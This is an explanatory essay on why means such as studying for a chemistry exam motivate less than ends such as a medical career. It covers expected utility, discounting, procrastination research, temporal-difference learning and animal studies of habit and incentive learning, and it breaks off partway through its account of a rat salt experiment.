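# Why instrumental goals often motivate less than terminal goals, and what links the appeal of an end to its means

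## Wanting a result and wanting the steps to it

People often want a result strongly but have little desire to take the steps they know it requires. Psychologists treat this as a problem of motivation and self-control, while philosophers ask how a desire for one thing can move a person to do another. For example, a student has wanted to become a doctor for years. Medical schools require chemistry, and she has a chemistry exam coming up. She is free tonight and sits down to study at eight, but at nine she still hasn't opened the book. If a friend asked whether the exam mattered, she would truthfully say that it did.

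### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal, also called an end or a final goal, is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something she wants because she believes it leads to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that instrumental values are desirable only on condition of their expected consequences, while terminal values are desirable without that condition. In his example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia, and he wants to save her life. English uses the word "want" for both. But if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, and he would still want to save her just as much.

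Yudkowsky also gives a small model of a decision, which shows where the value of a means comes from. The decider has a list of possible outcomes, a number for how good each one is (its utility, U), a list of possible actions, and a probability, P, for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of utility times probability:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

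Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. If she has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it, giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the decider gives it to her. Penicillin has no utility of its own. It is valuable only because it raises her chance of survival, so if the decider's beliefs about its effects change, its value can disappear or reverse even though the decider still cares about the same things.

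Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, makes the same distinction in terms of causally linked events. Terminal value is usually local, meaning that it can be assessed by looking at a single event, such as eating chocolate with enjoyment. An event's instrumental value is nonlocal because it depends on a real or expected future. Adding up the instrumental values along a chain therefore gives no meaningful total. The chemistry course, the exam and tonight's chapter all matter to the student because of one career, so summing their values would count that career three times.

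An action loses its instrumental value when it no longer helps bring about something the person wants. A man in Yudkowsky's essay wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he puts his car keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and he takes the keys out again. Likewise, if medical schools stopped requiring chemistry, or if the student decided on law, she would have no reason to read tonight's chapter unless she liked chemistry.

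Becoming a doctor may not itself be a terminal goal. She may want it to help patients, for the income, or because her mother is a doctor. Yudkowsky makes this point about crime, which people speak of reducing as if that were an end, when they mostly care about the lives and happiness that crime destroys. The example treats the career as the end because she wants it strongly and does the chemistry to get there.

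### The puzzle

The career requires the exam, the exam requires the reading, and she wants the career. Why does the wanting not reach the book?

In the decision model, the decider works out the expected utility of each action and performs the one that scores highest. The model has no separate motivation that could be missing, so the question cannot come up. People also manage quite long chains of means without trouble. A man who wants chocolate has no interest in car keys as such, but he doesn't have to talk himself into picking them up. Instrumental goals therefore don't generally fail to motivate, and an explanation of why the chemistry book stays unopened has to be consistent with how readily the man picks up his keys.

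Part of the contrast also comes from an uneven comparison. We judge the student's wish to be a doctor by what she says and plans, but her wish to study by whether she studies at eight in the evening instead of using her phone. A commenter on the forum post *Goals vs. Rewards* separated two distinctions that are easy to confuse here. One is between terminal and instrumental goals, and is not specific to humans. The other is between abstract long-term goals, which lead people to plan, and rewards, which prompt them to act at once. The career is a terminal goal, but a remote one. She would probably get out of her chair for a terminal goal she could satisfy that evening, such as eating something she likes.

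Some pre-medical students give up on chemistry because they find it too hard or no longer want to be doctors, so they are not examples of people who want an end but lack the motivation for its steps. Zhang, Kuncel and Sackett (2020), in *The process of attrition in pre-medical studies*, examined the course records of 15,442 American students who had named pre-medicine as their first choice of major and were fairly or very certain of it. Only 16.5 per cent completed the science courses that medical schools require. The heaviest losses came at the start, where 39 per cent passed a first semester of general chemistry, biology and physics. Students with better grades at school and college were more likely to finish, which suggests that many of the others found the work too hard. Lin, Parnami and colleagues (2013), in *The undergraduate premedical experience in the United States*, reviewed 19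 studies, including work from the early 1990s in which students decided against medical school because they had lost interest in medicine or because the job no longer matched what they had imagined. Once these students stopped wanting the career, they no longer needed chemistry to pursue it.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) gives three possible reasons why a person has no intention to act: she does not value the activity, does not feel able to do it, or does not believe it will produce the result she wants. The student in the example can value the reading, know she is able to do it, and believe it will get her what she wants, and still not do it.

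### Four ways to be less motivated

Saying that the chemistry "motivates her less" than the career could mean at least four things. She might judge it less valuable. It might have a weaker pull on her, where pull is how strongly an option draws a person to act at a given moment. She might enjoy it less. Or she might keep at it for a shorter time. These usually occur together, but not always, and an explanation of one may explain little about another.

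People can value a thing less just because someone presents it as a means. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments on this by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach. In one, people bid for a chef's knife and a cutting board with the same retail price. When the experimenters presented the knife as the main item and the board as something needed to use it, bids averaged $17.17 for the knife and $14.43 for the board. When they swapped the roles, the board drew the higher bids. In another experiment, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Want to Motivate People?* (2018), people bid about $23 for a book signed by its author, the economist Richard Thaler, while a separate group bid only about $12 for a tote bag with the same signed book inside. Participants who believed that one article was only preparation for understanding another also spent less time on it than on the second,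 whereas those who had to understand each article for its own sake divided their time equally. In *Get It Done*, Fishbach gives the everyday example of a diner who orders a $12 cocktail without hesitation but will circle the block to avoid paying $12 for parking.

The tote-bag result is hard to read as a considered judgement of value, because the bundle includes the book. Shaddy and Fishbach caution that participants rarely saw the two options side by side, and that a direct comparison might have changed the bids. The experiments do show that labelling something a means has an effect separate from how useful it is. A prerequisite is a means, so the chemistry course may appeal less because of that label, and also because students doubt its use. Afshar and Han (2014), in *Teaching and Learning Medical Biochemistry*, complain that many medical students and practising physicians see biochemistry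 as an unnecessary burden with little bearing on their daily work. A student can share that view and still be right that she needs to pass the exam.

Even if the student values the reading above anything else she could do this evening, she may feel little urge to do it. Her judgement gives her little warning of this. Yudkowsky suspects that, at least in moral matters, beliefs about means and beliefs about ends do not feel different in the way that sight feels different from sound, so "I have to pass chemistry" may seem to her as sincere as "I want to be a doctor". The clearest evidence that urges can differ from judgement comes from addiction, where the urge is too strong rather than, as with the student, too weak. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes intense urges to take a drug that persist despite a sincere desire to quit,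 sometimes months or years after the person has stopped.

Being drawn to something and enjoying it can also occur separately. Robinson and Berridge review experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions important for reward. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or went after any other reward, yet they showed the normal facial signs of liking a sweet solution when experimenters put it in their mouths. In addiction the reverse can happen, and a person can have strong urges for a drug they no longer expect to like much. These extreme cases show that attraction and enjoyment are distinct, though not that a healthy student's motivation works the same way. It is quite possible that she would find the chapter interesting by the third page, but that this does nothing to get her to start reading.

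Persistence is different again, because it concerns what happens after a student has begun. One student may open the book easily and drift off within ten minutes, while another who dreads it every evening and dislikes every page is still reading at midnight.

Philosophers have not settled which of these makes a desire strong. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* examines what property or properties people refer to when they call a desire strong or weak, but it limits its claims to things wanted for their own sake, because instrumental desires raise difficulties of their own. Behaviour is not a reliable guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves dispose her to serve that way, though she plainly has no desire to double-fault. If a disposition to act can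 exist without a desire, we should be slow to conclude from an hour at the desk with a closed book that the student does not really want to be a doctor.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychologists draw a related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to some separate outcome. These terms describe why a person is doing a particular activity, whereas "terminal" and "instrumental" describe what she wants and why she wants it. Becoming a doctor can therefore be the student's terminal goal without giving her any intrinsic motivation for tonight's reading.

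Extrinsic motivation need not be weak or forced. Ryan and Deci compare a pupil who does his homework only because he fears his parents with one who does it because she believes it is valuable for her chosen career. Both are extrinsically motivated, since neither does the work out of interest, but the second endorses the work and feels that she has chosen it. People can therefore have different kinds of motivation even when they are equally motivated.

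Researchers have mostly measured intrinsic motivation in one of two ways, which correspond to different senses of "motivates less". One is to ask people how interesting or enjoyable they find an activity, which measures enjoyment. The other is to tell people they don't have to do any more of a task, leave them alone with it and some distractions, and time how long they spend on it anyway. This is closer to measuring how strongly the task attracts them and how long they persist.

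An activity can be both a means and an end. In *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025) asked 2,000 American adults how useful and important their New Year's resolutions were, and how enjoyable and engaging they were to carry out. On a scale from 1 to 7, importance averaged 6.27 and enjoyment 5.41, and people who rated their resolution higher on one tended slightly to rate it higher on the other. The student, too, could study because the exam requires it and sometimes also because she wants to know why a reaction goes the way it does.

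The researchers then followed the participants for most of a year. Enjoyment at each survey predicted how well people said they had kept to their resolution by the next one, but importance did not. The relationship was modest (standardised coefficients of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08 across the three intervals), only 577 people answered the last survey, and success was self-reported. Almost everyone also rated their resolution as important, which left little variation in importance that could predict success. In a second study, in China, the result held after the researchers equalised the spread of the two measures. In their fourth study, an experiment, they asked people to try an app that scans products for their effects on health, presenting it to some as a fun game and to others as a useful tool. Over the next 24 hours, people given the fun description scanned 11.55 products on average, compared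 with 9.18 for those given the useful one.

A person may judge a step to be very important and still give it up, and those who persist tend to be the ones who enjoy doing it. People do not seem to expect this. When asked whether importance or enjoyment would better predict if they or someone else would stick to a healthy diet, participants in a follow-up study leaned towards importance. The student who keeps reminding herself how much the exam matters may only be strengthening a belief she already holds strongly.

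### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why someone who wants a career in medicine may not want to open her chemistry book, and different explanations may apply to different people or different evenings. The simplest is that studying is worth less to her than the career, because the reward is uncertain and distant and she has to make the effort tonight. Learning theory suggests that a step becomes appealing through experience of the rewards that follow it, and that she has not yet had that experience. Other psychologists think she may associate chemistry too weakly with medicine for any of medicine's appeal to transfer to it. A fourth explanation is that people's stated goals may be poorly connected to the urges that move them, so she can sincerely hold the goal and feel no urge to act on it. Finally, some philosophers hold that a person needs reason to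 get from wanting an end to wanting the means, and that her reason has failed to do this.

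## How doubt, delay and effort reduce the pull of a step

The student may value tonight's reading less than a film because the reading takes effort and its benefit is uncertain and delayed, so choosing the film need not be a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to the man with the car keys. Picking them up takes almost no effort, the chocolate is minutes away, and he is nearly certain of getting it, so the keys have almost all of the chocolate's value. On this view, a means motivates less than its end only because the route to the end is uncertain, slow or laborious.

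### Doubt

In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom applied to work a theory in which people weigh how much they want an outcome against how likely they are to get it. He divided the likelihood into two parts. Expectancy is a person's estimate that she can do what she sets out to do, and instrumentality is her estimate that doing it will bring the reward. Valence is how attractive she finds the reward. Her motivation is the product:

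Motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Suppose the student gives herself a 0.7 chance of passing the exam if she studies, and a 0.7 chance of becoming a doctor if she passes. The product is about 0.5, so doubt alone halves the value of studying. Each further uncertain step lowers that value again, and if she thinks any step is impossible, the career gives her no reason to study, however much she wants it. Her doubts may be well founded, since most of the American pre-medical students described earlier never finished the required science courses.

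Steel and König (2006), in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which expectancy times value often predicted behaviour over time rather weakly, and less well than people's stated intentions did. They suggest that this is because the formula leaves out time. Vroom's product is the same a month before the exam as on the night before, but students behave differently on those two evenings. The meta-analysis also gave some evidence that separating expectancy from instrumentality makes predictions worse, so Steel and König use a single figure, E, for both.

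### Delay

Discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as its arrival is delayed. The standard form in economics, which *Temptation* (2024) traces to Paul Samuelson's work in 1937, takes off the same proportion for every unit of time. A reward of value V that is D days away has a present value of

V × δ^D

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting. If δ is 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 when it is one day away, 81 when it is two days away and about 4 when it is thirty days away.

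Hyperbolic discounting takes off a large proportion for the first days of waiting and progressively less for later ones:

V / (1 + ΓD)

Here Γ (gamma) is the person's sensitivity to delay. If Γ is 0.5, a one-day wait cuts a reward's value from 100 to 67. Extending the wait from 30 days to 31 cuts it only from 6.25 to 6.06. According to Steel and König, hyperbolic functions tend to match people's choices more accurately than exponential ones, though economists still favour the exponential function because it is close to a purely rational model.

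The two forms of discounting differ in whether a person will stick to her plans. Suppose the student can either watch a film or study one evening, ten days before the exam. The film is worth 10 that evening. Studying is worth 50 after allowing for her doubts, but the reward comes ten days later. Under exponential discounting, each extra day before the evening multiplies both values by δ, so their ratio stays the same. She therefore prefers the same option on the night as she did a month ahead.

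Under hyperbolic discounting, with the evening D days away, the ratio of studying's value to the film's is

5 × (1 + ΓD) / (1 + Γ(D + 10))

When the evening is far off, this is close to 5, so studying is worth much more to her than the film. With Γ at 0.5, studying is still worth more the day before, at 7.7 against 6.7, so she goes to bed intending to study. On the evening itself, the film is worth 10 and studying 8.3. She now prefers the film, although she has learned nothing new about it or the exam. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal. Of the two forms, only the hyperbolic one produces it when the same discount rate applies to both options. A third form, which the economist David Laibson introduced in 1997, can also produce it. It keeps exponential discounting but also multiplies every future reward, though not immediate ones, by a fixed factor below 1.

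### Temporal motivation theory

Steel and König combined doubt, value and delay in what they call temporal motivation theory. In simplified form:

Motivation = E × V / (1 + ΓD)

The full version adds up an action's gains and losses separately and allows people to discount them at different rates. The 1 in the denominator keeps the result finite when there is no delay.

Suppose that for the student, studying has an E of 0.5 and a V of 100, and Γ is 0.5. A film tonight has an E of 1, a V of 10 and no delay, so it scores 10. Thirty days before the exam, studying scores 50 / 16, or about 3.1, so she watches the film. Eight days before, studying scores 50 / 5, or 10, which ties with the film. Two days before, it scores 25 and she studies, though the exam has mattered just as much to her throughout.

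Exponential discounting would also produce a late start like this, because the film is always available tonight while the exam gets closer, so the pull of studying would eventually exceed the pull of the film. Hyperbolic discounting is needed to explain why she breaks a plan she made the day before. Breaking that plan also makes her delay procrastination, which *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) defines as voluntarily putting off something one intended to do while expecting to be worse off for it.

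People can start equally late for different reasons. Steel and König imagine three students with an essay due on 15 December. Anne begins on 29 November. Betty, who cares less about grades and has less confidence in her ability, begins on 5 December. Colin, who wants good grades the most but is also the most impulsive, begins on 5 December too. Reassuring Betty that she can do the work might help her, but it would do little for Colin.

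The rise in motivation also depends on a known deadline. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025), a theoretical paper, considers deadlines that could fall at almost any time, as with the harm from an unhealthy habit. In the extreme case, the deadline is equally likely to arrive at every moment, and waiting never makes the task more urgent, so someone who prefers to put it off will keep preferring to unless something in her changes.

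### Evidence from procrastination

Steel's meta-analysis of procrastination combined 691 correlations from 216 works. People who disliked a task more were more likely to put it off (an average correlation of 0.40 across eight samples). Procrastination was also more common among impulsive people (0.41) and less common among people confident of their abilities (−0.38). Dislike of the task, impulsiveness and low confidence correspond roughly to low value, high sensitivity to delay and low expectancy. Perfectionism, a popular explanation, had almost no relationship with procrastination (−0.03).

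Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires students filled in about themselves. It compares procrastinators with other people, but doesn't compare how strongly one person feels drawn to a means and to its end. Steel had no correlations on the timing of rewards to pool, so he relied on other kinds of study for delay. In one line of experiments, pigeons chose to do much more work later rather than a small amount sooner for the same reward.

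Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tested the effect of delay more directly. Psychology students at New York University had to complete seven hours of research participation, whenever they chose, during a 109-day semester. Two weeks after the semester ended, the students made 51 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later, with a chance of being paid for one of those choices. Among the 84 students analyzed, those who discounted money more steeply tended to complete their hours later (r = 0.28).

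That correlation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation between students. Discount rates did not significantly predict the day a student started (0.18), the day she finished (0.21) or her score on a procrastination questionnaire (0.21). The starting day was a poor measure because the instructor asked everyone to do a first session within two weeks. The sample of 84 people is also too small to tell these coefficients apart. Of the three earlier studies that Zhang and Ma found, two detected no relationship, and the third found one only in tasks that paid people extra for finishing early.

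The worked example also assumes a discount rate about twice that of the most impatient student in Zhang and Ma's sample, who discounted money by 88 per cent over thirty days, a Γ of about 0.25. At that rate, the chemistry student would begin studying sixteen days before the exam instead of eight. At any rate below about 0.13, she would already prefer studying to the film thirty days before the exam. People may discount exam results more steeply than money, and the other figures in the example are invented, but ordinary impatience about money would not be enough to make her put off studying for three weeks.

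### Effort

The formula represents studying as a way of getting a delayed reward and leaves out how unpleasant studying is. People value a reward less when it takes more work to get, which is called effort discounting. That work may seem less burdensome when it is further in the future.

Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured how people discount effort and reward separately. In their main experiment, 43 adults chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, and between smaller efforts soon and larger ones later. The efforts included both physical and mental tasks. The researchers modelled the net value of doing a task after a delay of D days as

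R / (1 + k_R D) − C / (1 + k_E D)

where R is the reward, C is the cost of the effort, and k_R and k_E are the rates at which the person discounts each. On average their participants discounted effort more steeply than reward. For such a person, postponing a task makes the work look much easier and the reward only slightly smaller.

Suppose tonight's reading is worth 20 to the student and the effort subtracts 15, for a net value of 5. If her k_E is 0.2, the same effort tomorrow seems to subtract only 12.5. The exam is on the same day whichever evening she reads, so the reward stays at 20 and the net value rises to 7.5. Reading tomorrow therefore looks better, even though reading tonight is worth doing. When tomorrow comes, the effort subtracts 15 again, and the following evening looks better. Le Bouc and Pessiglione found that a model in which people make this choice again each day explained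 real delays better than one in which they settle on a date at the start.

In the laboratory, participants chose whether to do tasks immediately or the next day. At home, they had thirty days to return ten administrative forms, and were paid for taking part only if they did. People who discounted effort more steeply postponed more in the laboratory (a standardised coefficient of 0.40) and took longer to return the forms (0.46). The rate at which they discounted rewards predicted neither. The form result covers only 37 people because it excludes six who never returned the forms, and who may have been the worst procrastinators.

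Effort discounting also depends on how researchers ask about it. In a pilot with eight people, Le Bouc and Pessiglione gave an exact date for each effort, and participants showed no preference for later ones. The preference appeared in the main experiment, which gave deadlines instead and let people do the work at any time before them. The researchers suspected that a fixed date had made people dread the task and want to get it over with.

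Two other teams examined mental effort. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, asked people how much a $20 reward was worth to them if they had to do demanding mental work for it immediately, in a day or in a month. The reward lost more value when the work was harder and when it was sooner. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, a review that describes the experiment, notes that timing mattered only to people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* reports three experiments in which payment always came a month later, so only the timing of the work varied. Delaying the work made the offer more attractive only when the work was very demanding. A student who finds chemistry easy may therefore see little to gain by leaving it until tomorrow.

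If distance and effort weaken a step, breaking it into smaller pieces should help. In Steel and König's example of a ninety-day project, dividing the work into three subgoals, each worth 80 per cent of the whole, keeps it more attractive than distractions for thirty days instead of fifteen. Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, asked 238 people to spend fifteen minutes on a real task they had been putting off. Those who divided it into subtasks felt more engaged than a control group. Adding a reward didn't increase engagement further, but it did make people more willing to continue. A formula with a single score for motivation has no obvious way to represent the difference between engagement and willingness to continue.

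### Where payoff, delay and effort are not enough

This explanation makes a step's weak pull look reasonable. A student who doubts that studying will work, or who finds it very hard, has reason to rate it below the career, and she can discount future rewards at a constant rate without contradicting herself. Hyperbolic discounting is harder to defend, because it makes her abandon plans she had good reason to make and will wish she had kept.

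The explanation doesn't easily account for cases where one option appeals more than another with the same payoff, delay and effort. Shaddy and Fishbach's bidders favoured whichever item, the knife or the cutting board, was not labelled the accessory, though the label didn't make either item slower to arrive or harder to get. A defender could answer that the label changed what bidders thought each item was good for, and so changed V. Delay also can't explain Le Bouc and Pessiglione's example of people putting off redeeming gift vouchers, since the reward comes as soon as they act, though effort might explain it.

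A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes judge a step worth taking now and still don't take it. Steel found that procrastinators intend to work about as much as other people (procrastination correlates at −0.03 with intended work) but fall further short of their intentions (0.29). A preference reversal can explain this if the student has changed her mind by eight o'clock and now thinks the film is the better choice. But at nine she still says that reading would be the best use of the evening, and there may not even be a film. The formula gives one number for each option, and it wrongly predicts that she will read if that number measures her judgement. If the number instead measures the pull she feels, the formula leaves out her judgement and cannot explain why the two differ.

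The usual reply is that she has some difficulty or doubt she isn't mentioning. She may be tired: about 28 per cent of students in the surveys that Steel reviewed said they had put off work because they lacked the energy to begin. She may be afraid of finding that she can't follow the chapter. Or she may believe that she has to study but doubt that it has to be tonight, since one evening in thirty will hardly change her chances. Confidence that she can finish later lowers the value of starting now. Steel describes an experiment in which extremely optimistic people were more likely to delay an unpleasant task because they expected to finish in time anyway.

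Any of these could be true of her, but the reply needs evidence beyond the closed book. Steel writes that people, "by definition", pursue whatever has the highest utility, and on that definition no behaviour could count against the theory. To test the reply, researchers would have to measure a person's doubts and expected effort before she chooses, then predict whether she will start. They could also remove a suspected drawback, for instance by showing her that she can follow the first page, and see whether she reads on. A stricter test would compare an activity that someone regards as a means with one she regards as an end, when both have the same payoff, probability, delay and effort. If the two then had equal pull, hidden drawbacks or doubts would probably explain the original difference; otherwise, something else would have to.

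Zhang and Ma's study provides a little evidence on doubt. Almost all the students agreed that leaving their hours until the end of the semester increased the risk of not completing them (average rating 6.2 out of 7), but those who agreed more strongly did not do the work significantly earlier.

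## How animals and people learn to want what leads to reward

The student has known for years that medical schools require chemistry. In expectancy and discounting formulas, that knowledge is enough to give studying some value, which doubt, delay and effort then reduce. But some theories of learning imply that knowing a step leads to a reward gives the step no appeal at all. The step gains appeal only when someone takes it and a reward follows, usually many times. The man who wants chocolate has often picked up his keys, driven to the supermarket and come home with chocolate, whereas the student has never studied chemistry and then become a doctor.

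### Conditioned reinforcement

A reinforcer is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food reinforces a hungry animal's behaviour without training. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution made such outcomes rewarding because approaching them helped animals survive. A conditioned reinforcer starts out neutral and becomes reinforcing because it regularly comes before a reward. Dog trainers follow a click with food, and after enough pairings the click alone can reinforce a trick. Good marks may work on the student the same way if they have usually brought her praise.

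In 2012, the addiction researcher Roy Wise argued that the sight of food or of a lever can set off a craving only after the animal has associated it with the food's reinforcing effects. Robinson and Berridge (2013) quote him in order to disagree, in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who wrote with Berridge about addiction.)

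### How value moves back from a reward

Temporal-difference learning is an algorithm that describes how a reward could give value to steps that come well before it. After each step, the learner updates its estimate of that step's value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the step just taken and s′ is the one after it. V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the reward that will follow from s, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. r is the reward received immediately after s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the next step because it comes later. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience changes the estimate. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the step led to and what the learner expected. Discounting by γ is exponential, not hyperbolic, so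 it doesn't produce preference reversals.

Suppose a chain has five steps and ends in a reward of 1, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learning rate α of 0.5 and every value starting at zero. On the first trial, each of the first four steps leads only to another step worth nothing, so their values stay at zero. The fifth leads to the reward, so its value rises to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. On the second trial, the fourth step leads to a step now worth 0.5, so its value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, and each later trial carries value one step further back.

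| Trial | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| Settled | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first step has no value until the fifth trial and takes nine trials to reach half its settled value, while the last step takes only one. Some versions of the algorithm learn faster by updating several earlier steps at once. Engineers who train machines sometimes add rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping.

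An early step can therefore motivate the learner only weakly because she has not repeated the chain often enough, and even after endless practice, discounting makes it worth less than the last step. The chain from a chemistry chapter to a medical career is an extreme case, since people go through it at most once. If the student learns values only from experience, she must learn them from smaller rewards that recur, such as marks, praise or the satisfaction of solving a problem. A student whose evenings with the book have mostly ended in confusion and poor marks would have learned to place little value on opening it, however much she wants the career.

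### Stored values and planning

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two ways of estimating what will follow from a situation or an action. Model-free learning, of which the temporal-difference algorithm is an example, stores a single number for each situation or action. The number is available immediately but does not record which reward it came from. Model-based control uses an internal map of what leads to what. It searches a tree of possible futures and calculates an action's value from the outcomes at the ends of the branches.

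A man who hears that the supermarket has no chocolate and takes his keys back out of his pocket is planning with a model. If he relied only on stored values, he would drive there anyway, and the keys would lose their value gradually over several wasted trips.

Planning could give the student's chapter a value tonight, without any trials, which is a serious problem for the view that knowledge never motivates. Defenders of a learning account have to explain why planning doesn't control her behaviour at eight o'clock. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain relies on either planning or stored values, whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early on. Stored values should take over after long practice, when they have become accurate and using them avoids a long, error-prone calculation. For a medical career,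 the student has no completed trials from which to learn stored values, and planning would require her to search many years ahead, so the proposal doesn't clearly predict which method should control her behaviour.

Dayan and Berridge also mention research suggesting that expecting something unpleasant can cut a search short, like pruning a branch from the tree. If the student thinks of the chapter and then of getting lost on the second page, she may stop there, before her planning reaches the exam or the career. She could still trace the whole chain if a friend asked. Pruning would explain how someone can know a link but not use it when deciding, though nobody has shown that this happens when students avoid their books.

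### Outcome devaluation

Planning and stored values lead to different behaviour when a reward stops being worth having. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by using a drug to make it nauseous after it eats them. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it cannot learn anything new by pressing. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want, which psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. After extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, which is called a habit.

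A habit is therefore a means that still motivates action after losing its connection to the end. If the student studied at eight every evening for a year, she might open the book without effort, and keep doing so for a while after deciding to become a lawyer instead. That ease would not show that she felt any link between chemistry and medicine.

Experimenters have found it hard to produce such habits in people. In a 2009 study of 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who had trained for three days kept pressing keys for a snack they no longer wanted, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments with 304 people in all, and in none of them did longer training make people significantly less sensitive to devaluation.

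In one of the five, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent an unpleasant shock to either wrist. Some had two trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants they would get no more shocks there. Pressing fell by 74 per cent on average for the disconnected side and by 2 per cent for the other. Researchers tried to repeat the 2009 result in two further experiments, with 64 and 51 people. By the end, the three-day groups had pressed about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 for the one-day groups. All the groups shifted their effort away from the snack they had just eaten their fill of.

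These failures are consistent with people having habits. Participants still sometimes pressed for the unwanted snack, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a later study, used a game-like phone app and found that longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the app were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more training and rewards.

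It is also doubtful that human habits are simply stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people's reliance on model-free learning did not predict how they responded to devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, the app study linked model-free learning, which is usually assumed to underlie habits, to goal-directed behaviour.

### Incentive learning

To act for an outcome, an animal needs some estimate of what the outcome is worth to it now. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine tested where rats get that estimate. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made one group hungry and tested both groups without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Another group, which had already eaten one of the foods while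 hungry, adjusted their pressing to its higher value.

The rats that failed to press more were hungry and had learned that the lever produced food, but they had never eaten that food when hungry. They lacked what psychologists call incentive learning, which is learning through direct experience what an outcome is worth in a particular state of need. For the reverse case, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained while hungry did not press less after their hunger dropped unless they had previously eaten the pellets when less hungry. The size of this effect depended on how much training they had received. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, they worked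 harder for the solution only if they had first drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* found the effect in mice too, though its first test compared groups of only 5 and 11 animals.

These are probably the nearest animal cases to a student who knows what to do and isn't moved to do it, but the rats lacked something different. They knew what the lever did but had not learned how good the food would be. If the student resembles them, her problem is that she has never been a doctor, so she has no direct experience of the career's value to make chemistry appealing. Yet she does feel drawn to medicine. People can become attracted to a career through reading, imagination and what others tell them, while a rat has no comparable way to learn about a new food.

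A study could test whether incentive learning matters here by having a student follow a doctor at work for a week. If it does matter, studying chemistry should become more or less attractive to her, even if her belief that medical schools require it stays the same.

### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge found that a signal can become attractive without any such experience. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. Each time, the rat then got a squirt of salt solution in its mouth. The solution was about as salty as the Dead Sea, and rats find it disgusting. A second lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

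The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitated a severe lack of salt, which the animals had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without the squirt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found the solution disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, and the salt lever became much less attractive once their salt levels had returned to normal.

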